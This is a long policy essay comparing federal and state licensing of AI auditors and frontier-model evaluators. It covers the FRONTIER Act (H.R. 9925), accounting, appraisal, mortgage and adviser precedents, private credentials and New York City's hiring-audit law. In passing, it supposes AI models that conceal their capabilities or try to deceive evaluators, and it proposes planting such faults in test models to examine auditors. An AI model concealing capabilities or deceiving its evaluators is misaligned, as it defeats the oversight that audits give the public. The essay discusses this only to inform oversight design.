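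The simplest argument for a single federal licence is the small number of likely applicants and clients. Of the nine organisations with recent access to frontier models, two are government institutes, which leaves seven that might apply for a licence. Very few developers would need to hire them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes the co-sponsor Scott Franklin referring to a "handful of companies". If each state issued its own licence, fifty offices would mostly examine the same seven applicants for the benefit of the same few clients.

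State licensing also offers little benefit when developers sell the same model in every state. A federal office would be responsible to everyone a missed danger might harm, not only to people in the evaluator's home state.

Officials may need classified information to judge whether some tests, such as those for nuclear weapons risk, are any good, and only the federal government can clear people to see it. State licensing boards would have to take such tests on trust. This is probably the hardest argument for supporters of state licences to answer, although H.R. 9925 makes little use of it. The bill provides for secure handling of reports but does not require Commerce to clear IVO staff or share classified information with them.

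Few experts can assess an evaluator's methods, and evaluators and developers are competing for them. A single federal office might recruit twenty, but fifty state offices could not each recruit even two without taking too many from the organisations they were meant to license. A single office would also receive every IVO's reports. If one IVO kept finding fewer problems than the others, the office could notice this and order a second assessment to check its findings.

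A federal licence would also make it simpler to deal with an evaluator that hid the fact that a developer had paid it, because one revocation would end its work as an IVO everywhere. However, H.R. 9925 does not stop an organisation that has lost its licence from carrying out the annual audits, which require no licence, if a developer still considers it competent.

The office may also find it hard to revoke a licence. A very large developer whose IVO lost its licence would have to find another among very few, and the bill sets no grace period for doing so. The office would know that revoking one IVO's licence could put a developer in breach of the law and overload the other IVOs.

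Supporters also say that licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical rules. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that frontier AI needs rules that can change as capabilities and best practice do, and that licensed verifiers provide this where standards fixed in law would not. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, calls for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement published by Lori Trahan's office in *What They’re Saying*. Given the bill's immunity clause, that accountability would have to come from the licensing office or from clients, and clients may prefer a lenient verifier.

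Trahan's office chose which statements to publish, so they are a poor guide to general opinion, but several contain criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, then said it had flaws and passing it looked like "a pretty heavy lift". The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on frontier AI auditing, wanted clearer auditing provisions and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

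Industry has been more guarded. TechNet, a technology trade group, called for a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and welcomed the bill as a further step in the discussion. This supports federal rules in general but does not commit TechNet's members to any position on licences.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

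H.R. 9925 already covers much of this. It requires outside assessment, gives IVOs access to people and systems, and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend training. But it has no waiting period, and the Secretary may intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. IVOs also get access on request, whereas Amodei wants evaluators on the premises.

A waiting period would make the choice of evaluator matter more. An IVO that reports every six months can spend some weeks on a difficult question, but evaluators who had to examine a much stronger model within a 60-day pause would need staff, computers and tests ready before the pause began. A body licensing evaluators for that work would have to test their readiness as well as their knowledge, and a developer losing money each day would have a strong interest in who held a licence.

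Amodei's support helps advocates of federal rules, but it also makes them easier to attack. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could bear strict rules more easily than a small rival could. The charge is weaker against the licensed tier of H.R. 9925, because a company with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years would not have to hire an IVO.

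### The federal regulator of company auditors

The closest American precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose accounts the firm Arthur Andersen had approved. State boards had licensed the accountants involved, and the profession had largely supervised its own work.

The new board did not replace state licences. A firm that wants to audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, and its application must give its state licence numbers and those of its accountants. This registration works as a licence, because an unregistered firm may not audit a listed company. The board also writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can fine firms or bar them from the field. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three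 years if it audits 100 or fewer.

The inspections are the most useful part of the precedent. Inspectors check selected audits to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They found too little evidence in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These rates overstate how often auditors fail, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But the rates are still high for an old profession with a national examination, detailed standards and two decades of federal inspection, which suggests that a licence alone would not make AI assessments reliable.

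H.R. 9925 copies the control over entry but not the regular inspections. The Under Secretary could ask to see an IVO's supporting materials and order a repeat assessment, and regulations might add inspections, but the bill does not require any. If the office relied on the IVOs' own reports, it would tend to learn of poor work only after something had gone wrong. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says the lessons of finance are reflected in another clause, which requires GAO to report every year on whether the IVOs remain independent of the AI industry. However, GAO's reports would describe the market as a whole, so they could not replace inspections of individual IVOs' files.

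The accounting board's own staff have also been a weak point. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former board staff helped KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training examinations. AI evaluation is a far smaller field, in which officials and the staff of IVOs and developers will often be former colleagues. Yet H.R. 9925 does not require the Under Secretary or members of the expert panels to wait before joining an AI company or an IVO. Minnesota's bill would have imposed a waiting period on its licensing council.

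The 2025 House budget bill that contained the ten-year ban on state AI laws would also have abolished the board and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints its members. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the board did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman.

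If the House had succeeded, auditors of listed companies would still have held state licences, and state boards could still have revoked them. Under H.R. 9925, an IVO would hold only a federal licence. The accounting precedent is therefore good evidence for federal supervision of the most important audits, but it comes from a system that also has state licences.

### An office without a budget

The federal scheme depends on one official, the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that H.R. 9925 establishes this position in a single line of its definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on safety frameworks, IVO licences and the modification of models, and set up two confidential reporting systems. The June draft gave CAISI $100 million a year and the power to pay experts above ordinary federal rates,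 but H.R. 9925 authorises no money and grants no hiring powers. The only fees it provides for are charged to developers to fund a register of developers.

The accounting board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, mainly from fees on listed companies. The Under Secretary would need far less, because the board supervises many more firms than an AI licensing office would. But the office would need experts before it could judge any applications, and developers can pay those experts several times a federal salary.

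Setting up a new office would also take time. The commentary on the implementing office notes that CAISI recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. It doubts that CAISI will work well soon, but thinks a new office would probably be no better. Even the accounting board, which could draw on an established profession and existing standards, did not require American firms to register until October 2003, fifteen months after Congress passed the law.

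The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so the office would be easier to fill than the board of the insurance agents' national body, which never opened because nobody appointed its members. But an official whom the Secretary appoints alone, for no fixed term, could hardly resist pressure from a president who disliked the scheme or wanted to favour one developer. Such an official could stall the scheme simply by issuing no licences. If H.R. 9925 also stopped states from imposing their own audit duties, no other regulator could take over the work.

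Supporters could fix much of this while keeping the single federal licence. Congress could restore the June draft's funding and hiring powers, charge fees to the developers who need IVOs, and give the head of the office a fixed term. These changes would add little to the bill's length, although the funding might lose it some votes.

### A duty that waits for the first licence

Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with capacity to take on a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed nobody. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive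 until that summer.

The clause fixes a real problem in the June draft, under which the duty would have begun a year after enactment even if no licensed IVO existed, leaving developers unable to comply. But under H.R. 9925, developers could benefit from a strict licensing office, because each application it rejected could postpone their obligations. The bill also gives them a reason to lobby for requirements that few applicants could meet, which they could defend as high standards.

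The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for licensed assessors "will take years to set up", while the limits on state law would apply at once. This is right about IVOs but leaves out the unlicensed annual audit, which large and very large developers would need within a year of enactment. On the same assumed timetable, that audit would be due by January 2028, just when Illinois's audits are to begin, and would cover much the same questions. While the federal office was getting ready, the public would lose little of what state law now requires on audits, but it would lose the chance that a state might require something stronger.

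ARI also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, and that it leaves developers to decide first whether a risky model's benefits justify its release. The June draft did protect whistleblowers, which would also have helped the licensing office, since a developer's employees may know that their company has misled an IVO long before the IVO finds out.

A fixed start date with a fallback would deal with most of the delay. Congress could require assessments from a set date. If no IVO had a licence by then, it could have government evaluators carry out the assessments or let state audit rules continue, as AVERI proposed.

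### A threshold that can only rise

The whole scheme applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power was a convenient measure when the strongest models reliably used the most of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to Kaplan, better methods have lately improved models more than added computing power has.

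The bill would probably still cover Anthropic, because a company counts as a frontier developer if it has ever trained, or begun to train, a single model above the computing threshold. The bill also counts computing cumulatively, so further training could push a model over the threshold. But a developer's safety framework has to cover only its "frontier models", and the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of those models. An IVO could therefore assess Anthropic while some of the company's most capable systems fell outside the assessment that the law required.

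The Under Secretary could not correct this. The bill tells the office to set the threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, but allows the office only to raise it. The sponsors presumably wanted to assure smaller companies that the rules would not spread to them. The revenue and spending tests already exclude those companies, so Congress could let the office lower the computing threshold without bringing them in. Congress could also drop the computing test for very large developers and have IVOs assess whichever of their models are most capable. Illinois's act uses the same figure of 10^26, so H.R. 9925 as introduced would extend the mistake nationwide, while a corrected bill would improve on state law.

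## The case for state licences under federal minimum standards

Congress can also set a minimum standard and leave the licensing to the states. It did so in 1989 for real estate appraisers and in 2008 for people who arrange mortgages. In 1996 it chose a different compromise for investment advisers, assigning large firms to a federal regulator and small ones to the states. All three systems still operate, though none has worked entirely as planned.

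### Mortgage loan originators

State regulators built a shared licensing database for the mortgage business on their own initiative and launched it in January 2008, according to *NMLS At 15 Years*, a history by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS). States could choose whether to use it. The SAFE Act, which became law that July during the mortgage crisis, made it compulsory and added a national standard for mortgage loan originators, the people who take applications for home loans and negotiate their terms.

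A new loan originator at a mortgage broker in Ohio must take at least 20 hours of approved courses, score at least 75 per cent on a written test and submit fingerprints for a criminal-record check. A felony conviction in the past seven years disqualifies an applicant, and one for fraud does so permanently. Ohio issues the licence and may demand more than these federal minimums. A shared registry gives each originator a permanent number, so other states can look up the same record. An originator who wants clients in Tennessee still needs a Tennessee licence, but the courses and test result count there too.

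NMLS's *Background on Professional Standards* explains that bank employees who do the same job only have to register. Federal agencies already supervise the banks, but a borrower may not know that only some originators have passed a test.

Congress cannot order a state to run a licensing scheme, so the act gave states up to two years to pass a law and let the federal housing department (HUD) license originators directly in any state that failed to set up a scheme. That power now belongs to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which can also replace the registry if it fails, under CFPB's *§ 1008.201 Scope of this subpart*. Every state passed a law, and neither agency seems ever to have used the power. HUD was slower than the states. Its final rule on minimum standards and oversight of states, *SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act* (2011), came out on 30 June 2011, almost three years after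 the act.

In 2022, regulators from more than 40 states settled with 441 mortgage originators who had falsely claimed to have completed their annual courses. The shared registry made a joint case easier, but the fraud also showed that attendance records are weak proof of training. Public reviews that grade each state's mortgage licensing are hard to find, so the states' quick compliance is better evidence that they passed the required laws than that they enforce them well.

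### Real estate appraisers

An appraiser estimates what a property is worth, usually so that a lender can decide how much to lend against it. In the 1980s hundreds of savings and loan associations got into financial trouble, partly because faulty or fraudulent appraisals had justified loans larger than the property was worth. Congress responded with Title XI of the 1989 savings and loan reform law, which allows only state-licensed or state-certified appraisers to do the appraisals that federal rules require of banks, thrifts and credit unions.

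GAO's *Real Estate Appraisals* (2012) describes how Title XI divides the work:

- The Appraisal Foundation, a private nonprofit, sponsors one board that writes standards for appraisals and another that sets minimum education, experience and examination requirements for appraisers.
- States license appraisers, investigate complaints and punish misconduct. They must meet the private board's requirements and may exceed them.
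- The Appraisal Subcommittee, a small federal agency whose board members come from the banking and housing agencies, reviews the states, monitors the foundation and keeps a national registry.

The subcommittee could "derecognise" a state that did not comply, which would bar every appraiser licensed there from doing federally required appraisals. Lenders in that state could hardly have continued to operate, so states had a strong reason to set up programmes.

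The states still needed more time than Congress had given them. The original deadline was 1 July 1991. In May of that year the Office of Thrift Supervision (1991) announced a six-month extension for states found to have made substantial progress, and the subcommittee made that finding for every state. Congress then moved the deadline to the end of 1992, as an amendment note in the *2019 US Code* (2019) records. By September 1992 all fifty states had programmes and nearly 60,000 appraisers had credentials, according to *Implementation Status and Unresolved Issues*, a GAO review. But the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported an estimate that California might have 40,000 working appraisers, more than four times the number it had licensed. California had never licensed appraisers before, so it did not know how many it had.

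The whole process took almost three and a half years. If Congress passed a similar law for AI auditors in mid-2027 and states moved at the same pace, the licences would be in place in late 2030, nearly three years after Illinois's first audits are due to begin.

### How appraisers cross state lines

Title XI gives appraisers a right to temporary practice. An Ohio appraiser with a job in Tennessee registers there and gets a permit for that assignment. The Appraisal Subcommittee's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules. Tennessee must normally issue the permit within five business days, may charge no more than $250 and must generally keep the permit valid for at least six months. It may not impose its own education, experience or examination requirements. As with accountants, the host state's law governs the work, and if Tennessee disciplines the appraiser, Ohio must consider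 doing so too.

Congress at first told the subcommittee only to encourage reciprocity for permanent second licences. In 2010 Congress made reciprocity a condition of doing the federal work. Under the *2020 US Code* (2020), a state's appraisers lose that work unless the state has a policy of issuing reciprocal licences to qualified appraisers from other states. To qualify, an appraiser must come from a state that complies with Title XI and has licensing requirements at least as strict as the host's. A state that exceeds the federal minimum can therefore still turn away people licensed under weaker rules.

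GAO found that reviewers reported no breaches concerning reciprocity between 2007 and 2010. This is weak evidence of how willingly states accepted each other's appraisers, because they had no duty to do so for most of those years.

### Weak enforcement behind a common standard

The same reviews found 199 breaches of other kinds. The largest group, 69, concerned enforcement, mostly slow investigation of complaints. Reviewers had cited one state for this in every review since 2000. Another 59 concerned applications, including cases where a state certified people without the required experience. A minimum standard is worth much less if the state doesn't check that applicants meet it.

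Underfunding was part of the problem. Fifteen of the 47 state agencies that answered GAO's question said they had too little money to carry out their duties. At least 19 states had moved fees collected by their appraisal agencies into their general funds.

The federal supervisor could do little about any of this, because its only formal sanction until 2010 was derecognition. It had never used that sanction, because shutting down a state's mortgage lending was out of proportion to a backlog of complaints. Congress then let the supervisor impose lesser penalties on states, suspend an appraiser from the registry for up to 90 days and make grants to state agencies.

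Results now look better, though not in every state. In 2025 the Appraisal Subcommittee completed 37 reviews of state appraiser programmes and rated 7 excellent, 20 good, 8 in need of improvement and 2 not satisfactory. A typical review involves more than paperwork. Staff spent three days on Virginia's programme in spring 2026 before rating it "Good", according to the subcommittee's *ASC Compliance Review of Virginia's Appraiser Regulatory Program* (2026).

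But the reviewers are also short of staff. At the end of 2025, six of the subcommittee's 21 listed posts were vacant, including two of the six posts for managers who carry out reviews. The Nevada Real Estate Division's *Compliance Caseload Report* said that turnover at the subcommittee had delayed the state's rating. It also listed eight investigations that had run for more than a year.

Licensing also did not protect appraisers from pressure. In the mid-2000s some reported that loan officers and mortgage brokers were pushing them to overvalue homes so that loans would go through. They had licences, national standards and federal guidance on independence, but they depended on lenders for work. AI auditors whom developers choose and pay would depend on those developers in the same way.

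### Investment advisers

Until 1996 the SEC and the states both regulated investment advisers, who manage clients' money or advise on it. Congress then divided advisers by size, so that those managing more than $25 million generally registered with the SEC and smaller ones with their states. Congress did not need to force states to comply, because the SEC would register advisers in any state that did not regulate them, such as Wyoming, which had no adviser law until 2017.

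In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act raised the dividing line to $100 million. *The IA Switch*, by NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, says that Bernard Madoff's fraud had drawn attention to how rarely the SEC examined advisers. Congress hoped that the SEC would concentrate on the largest firms and that states would watch the rest more closely. NASAA had campaigned for the change, so its account of how well it worked calls for some caution.

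The move took from July 2010 to February 2013, even though both sets of regulators already existed. The SEC and the states had to change their rules, forms and shared filing system. All fifty states signed an agreement to lend each other resources, and NASAA ran a joint review for firms that had to register in between four and fourteen states. (A firm that would otherwise have to register in fifteen or more can choose the SEC instead.)

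NASAA had expected up to 4,000 firms to move to state oversight, but only about 2,100 did. Some firms closed or merged, and others grew enough to stay with the SEC, according to InvestmentNews' *Fewer advisers than expected switch to state oversight*. InvestmentNews' *SEC identifies 'switch' laggards* (2012) reported that in September 2012 the SEC warned 293 firms they could lose their registration because they had still not moved. Most of the firms it eventually struck off had already gone out of business.

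It is less clear whether investors gained. InvestmentNews' *After 'the switch,' state regulators pounced on advisers changing jurisdiction* (2013) attributes a rise in state activity to the move. In 2012, applicants withdrew 3,564 licence applications during state vetting, 27 per cent more than in 2011, and states denied or revoked another 736 licences. But withdrawals outnumbered the firms that moved, so other applicants must have made many of them. Economists who later studied the advisers who moved also judged state supervision less favourably.

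### A national test for AI auditors

The SAFE Act's method would suit AI auditors if someone could write a good test. The details here are extrapolated from mortgage licensing. Congress could have CAISI, the federal model-testing body, set two tests. People who lead audits would take a written test on evidence, sampling, independence and how AI models work. Organisations would take a practical test. Examiners could train faults into a model, such as a tendency to conceal what it can do, and record how many each applicant found and how many it reported that weren't there.

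States would issue the licences, check applicants' finances for ties to developers and handle complaints. Results and disciplinary records would go into one registry. Illinois could then require a licence instead of leaving developers to judge whether an auditor has "demonstrated competence", and a Chicago firm would not have to prove its skill again in California.

The practical test would be hard to keep useful. Examiners can plant only the faults they have thought of, and an evaluator may do well on those but miss something new in a real model. Examiners would also have to replace the test often, since applicants would learn what to look for.

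A federal backstop would also work differently for AI evaluators than for mortgage originators. Every state had a reason to license mortgage originators because they worked in every state, but most states have no evaluator of frontier models and may never have one. If CAISI licensed evaluators wherever a state had no programme, as the CFPB can for mortgage originators, it would probably license them in most of the country. For frontier work, this design could therefore come close to a single federal licence. It makes more sense for audits of hiring and lending tools, where many more firms do the work and state officials already enforce the relevant laws.

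### A private standards board

Title XI could serve as a model for keeping the standards current without requiring Congress or fifty state legislatures to rewrite them. Adapting it to AI is again an extrapolation. A private foundation would sponsor one board to write methods for AI audits and evaluations and another to set auditors' qualifications. States would license auditors who met the qualifications, and a federal agency would review the states every two years and publish their grades.

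Experts could revise a test method in months, and state laws could adopt each new version automatically. But developers could dominate the boards, since they employ many of the experts. In appraisal, the federal subcommittee monitors the private boards and helps fund them but does not write their standards. For AI, Congress would do well to limit developers to a minority of seats and let the federal agency reject standards it considers too weak.

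Congress would also need to give developers a reason to use licensed auditors. Federally regulated lenders must use licensed appraisers for certain loans. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a federal duty on developers to hire a licensed auditor, or a rule that federal agencies may buy models only from developers who have done so. More than 70 per cent of home mortgages made between 2006 and 2009 were small enough to be exempt from Title XI's appraisal rule, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, generally insisted on an appraisal anyway. Insurers or large corporate customers could likewise insist on AI audits that federal law did not require.

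Two features of the appraisal system seem especially worth copying. The first is a temporary permit lasting at least six months, which would let a team like the one Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI for four months work without a second licence. The second is the subcommittee's power under Title XI to waive the licensing requirement where appraisers are scarce. It did so for North Dakota in 2019, and GAO later reviewed the decision, according to Valuation Review. A similar power would help if too few AI auditors qualified at first, although developers would have a strong incentive to argue that the shortage continued.

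Derecognising California would disqualify every auditor licensed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's home state. A federal agency would probably never risk that, so it would need smaller penalties from the start. For example, it could take over new applications from a state that was approving unqualified auditors.

### Federal licences for frontier evaluators, state licences for the rest

The advisers' system suggests federal licences for evaluators of frontier models and state licences for auditors of tools that screen job applicants or borrowers. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, draw a similar line for AI law in general. They think the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of general-purpose models, which is a national business and raises national security risks. They think states are better placed to regulate many uses of AI, such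 as in housing and insurance, because states know the local markets. They do not discuss licences for auditors, so applying their line to auditors extends their argument. H.R. 9925 also has two tiers, but its tiers are for developers, and the lower tier requires no licence.

This division matches what each level of government knows. The arguments that a federal office is needed because experts are scarce and some information is classified apply to frontier work, while state civil rights and insurance officials already know how to recognise unlawful discrimination in their own markets. A small firm that compares how often a hiring tool selects men and women would not have to satisfy a federal office concerned with catastrophic risks.

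Congress should divide auditors by the kind of work they do, not by firm size as it does with investment advisers. METR is tiny compared with Accenture, but it examines some of the most powerful models in the world. A firm that does both kinds of work would need both licences.

### Two layers of cost

Critics of mixed systems object that everyone pays for two regulators. In 2003 GAO's *Regulatory Programs* recorded complaints from the appraisal industry about differing state rules, high fees and weak enforcement. Some interviewees wanted only the states to regulate the industry.

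Federal oversight costs little per appraiser because there are so many appraisers. The subcommittee budgeted about $8.4 million for 2026, less than $100 for each of the roughly 90,000 credentials then in its registry. The same budget split among 100 AI auditors would come to $84,000 each, before any state fees.

Supporters can reply that an AI programme could be much smaller and that auditors need not pay for it. A federal agency would have only a few state programmes to review at first, and Congress could charge the developers, which have billions of dollars in revenue. A common test would also save auditors the cost of proving the same skills to several states. This reply is convincing for audits of ordinary business tools. For the seven or so private organisations that evaluate frontier models, a state licence seems unlikely to add enough to a federal one to justify even a modest second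 bureaucracy.

### Minimums that become maximums

A federal minimum may also discourage states from asking for more. Companies can tell a legislature that Congress has already decided what is safe, and a state with stricter rules may worry about losing business. Temporary permits for appraisers also limit, to some extent, what states can require. Tennessee can require extra education of its own appraisers but not of a visitor from Ohio, so it can hold the visitor only to Ohio's standard.

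Congress sometimes intends a federal standard to be the most that states can require. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how food manufacturers, facing many state labelling bills in the late 1980s, asked for a single national rule. Congress wrote a tough one and let states enforce it but not change it. AI companies may want the same bargain, and might support a federal minimum only if it also stopped states from going further.

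The best protection is to specify in the statute which federal standards states may exceed. Auditors gain most from uniform tests of skill, since those are expensive to repeat. States could still set stricter rules on conduct, such as forbidding auditors to accept free computing from developers, and apply them to auditors licensed elsewhere. An auditor could then use one examination result in every state but would have to follow local rules on independence. This would leave some of the friction that reciprocity has always caused, but a weak federal rule on conflicts of interest would not prevent states from setting stricter ones.

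### Disputes over the boundary

If auditors are divided between state and federal regulators, firms near the boundary will cross it or dispute which side they belong on. In 2012 an investment adviser could keep its SEC registration with $90 million under management instead of $100 million, a margin meant to stop firms from switching back and forth as markets moved. Even so, a strong month for shares may have kept some firms registered with the SEC, according to InvestmentNews' *Fewer advisory firms make the switch to state oversight* (2012).

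The line between a frontier model and an ordinary tool is harder to draw than one based on money under management, which is at least easy to count. For example, a bank might use a chatbot built on a frontier model to screen loan applicants, and a state-licensed auditor might find that it turns down too many applicants of one race. If the bank's own instructions caused this, the auditor can say so and the bank can fix it. But if the cause is in the underlying model, the auditor may have no access to the model and no licence to examine it.

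A workable rule would base the choice of licence on the question the auditor was hired to answer. An auditor checking whether a bank lends fairly would need a state licence, even if the fault lay in the model, while an evaluator testing whether the model could help make a weapon would need a federal one. A state auditor who traced a problem to the model would need the right to refer it to a federally licensed evaluator, who would need the right to get an answer from the developer. Congress could also let federally licensed firms do state work after notifying the state, as long as they passed any test on that state's discrimination law. Some cases would still be unclear, but there are few frontier evaluators and developers, so a federal office could settle most of these cases one at a time, which the SEC could never have done for thousands of advisers.

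## The case against licensing AI auditors yet

Licensing depends on someone being able to tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. Critics say nobody can yet do this reliably for AI, so a licence would shut people out without giving the public much assurance. Some want to wait for better standards, while others object to government licensing in general.

### No agreed way to judge an auditor

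In July 2025, when AB 1405, California's registration law for AI auditors, was still a bill, the California Chamber of Commerce urged a state Senate committee to wait. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written account of the hearing, the Chamber called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a register without these standards and frameworks would encourage audits of uneven quality and create distrust.

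The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, said in a statement quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources to do the work. BSA also objected to AB 1405 and its companion, SB 813, which both became law in September 2026, because it feared that a California-specific regime would add to fragmentation while national and international standards were still developing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. OpenAI supported both laws.

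The lack of standards is a strong objection to a true licence, because an examiner needs to know which answers are right. It is a weaker objection to AB 1405, which registers auditors without judging their skill. Its independence rules also partly fill one of the gaps BSA complained about. The fragmentation objection supports a common national standard at least as well as it supports having no licence.

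Both groups also represent businesses that might have to pay for audits. BSA preferred impact assessments, which companies commonly carry out on their own systems. These would avoid the shortage of auditors, but they would lack the independence that makes an outside audit worth having.

The committee's analysis quotes a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which expected the government to help develop certifications for auditors. Until there were agreed standards, the agency wanted auditors to disclose their methods so that others could evaluate them. Governments can require this disclosure now without deciding which auditors are competent.

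### Fewer auditors and higher prices

Economists have a broader objection to licensing. Milton Friedman made the classic argument in 1962 that licensing keeps people out of an occupation and lets those already in it, who are usually the ones asking for licences, charge more. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing usually went with higher prices, while most studies found no improvement in quality. Those studies covered established occupations, so they are only a rough guide to AI evaluation.

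Wrongly rejecting competent applicants could do more harm in a field this small. If a state turns away a hundred competent electricians, householders can still find one. But only about seven private organisations have recently had access to frontier models. If a licensing office rejected two of them for accepting free computing from developers, about five would be left for every developer that needed an assessor, and some of those specialise in a single kind of risk.

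A licence could also protect existing auditors from competition. Officials would probably ask them for advice on the rules, since few others know the subject, and the rules might then favour their methods. A requirement that seems sensible, such as previous experience of testing frontier models, would exclude any newcomer that developers had not already allowed to test their models. Developers would then have a large say in who could qualify to audit them.

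The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of regulatory capture in its review of the June 2026 draft of the federal bill. But it also said private assessors could make it harder for a government to use unfounded safety claims to block a disfavoured company's models. Licensing weakens that protection if the same government can threaten to revoke an assessor's licence.

The economic argument is stronger the more selective the credential is. It applies to H.R. 9925 and Minnesota's bill, under which officials would judge each applicant's methods, but hardly applies to California's register. Extra auditors are also of little value if they are careless or lenient.

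### What private credentials test

Critics of licensing can point to three private systems that already give some evidence of competence.

The first is accreditation under international standards. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and check that people follow the procedures. They normally return every year and repeat the full assessment after three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements the general rules for certification bodies with requirements specific to AI, such as what their auditors must know. An accreditation body checks the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.

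Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an accredited American firm. National accreditation bodies have agreements to accept one another's work, so accreditation can be recognised across borders without a government licence. But the certificate covers the company's management and does not require auditors to test its models, so a developer could follow every procedure and still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

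ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, certifies individuals. Candidates for its Advanced in AI Audit credential must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own or a CPA licence. They then take a multiple-choice exam on AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. Passing shows that an experienced auditor has learned about AI, but not that they can design an experiment to uncover a model's hidden behaviour.

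Accounting firms offer attestation, in which they give an opinion on whether a client's statement is true under stated criteria. For example, a developer might state that it tested every model it released in 2026 for biological risks, as its safety framework required. The firm would examine records, question staff and perhaps bring in a specialist. The criteria must be objective and measurable enough for different practitioners to reach similar conclusions. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes a similar approach, adapting methods from financial auditing and deriving criteria for audits of hiring tools.

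Attestation is only partly an alternative to licensing, because the American accountants who issue these reports hold state licences. It also has the same limit as the other two systems, since an accountant could confirm that the developer ran its biological tests without being able to judge whether the tests would have detected a dangerous model.

None of the three tests the ability to evaluate a frontier model. The nearest international standard is probably ISO/IEC 17025, under which laboratories gain accreditation for particular test methods, but few methods for testing frontier models are settled enough for that. An excellent evaluator might hold none of these credentials, and an organisation with all of them could still miss a model's attempt to deceive it.

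Because of this gap, private credentials cannot yet do the job that supporters of licensing want done. But professional bodies have a strong commercial reason to develop a good test of frontier evaluation, and a state agency with less expertise seems unlikely to produce one sooner. The existing credentials are more useful for checking whether a developer kept its promises, as Illinois requires.

### New York City's experiment

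New York City already requires AI audits without licensing the auditors. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The auditor must be independent, but no agency approves auditors.

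The audit's main result is an "impact ratio". If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it and still comply by publishing the figure.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

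These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor in a decision, is the only factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their hiring meets this test, and outsiders cannot check. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

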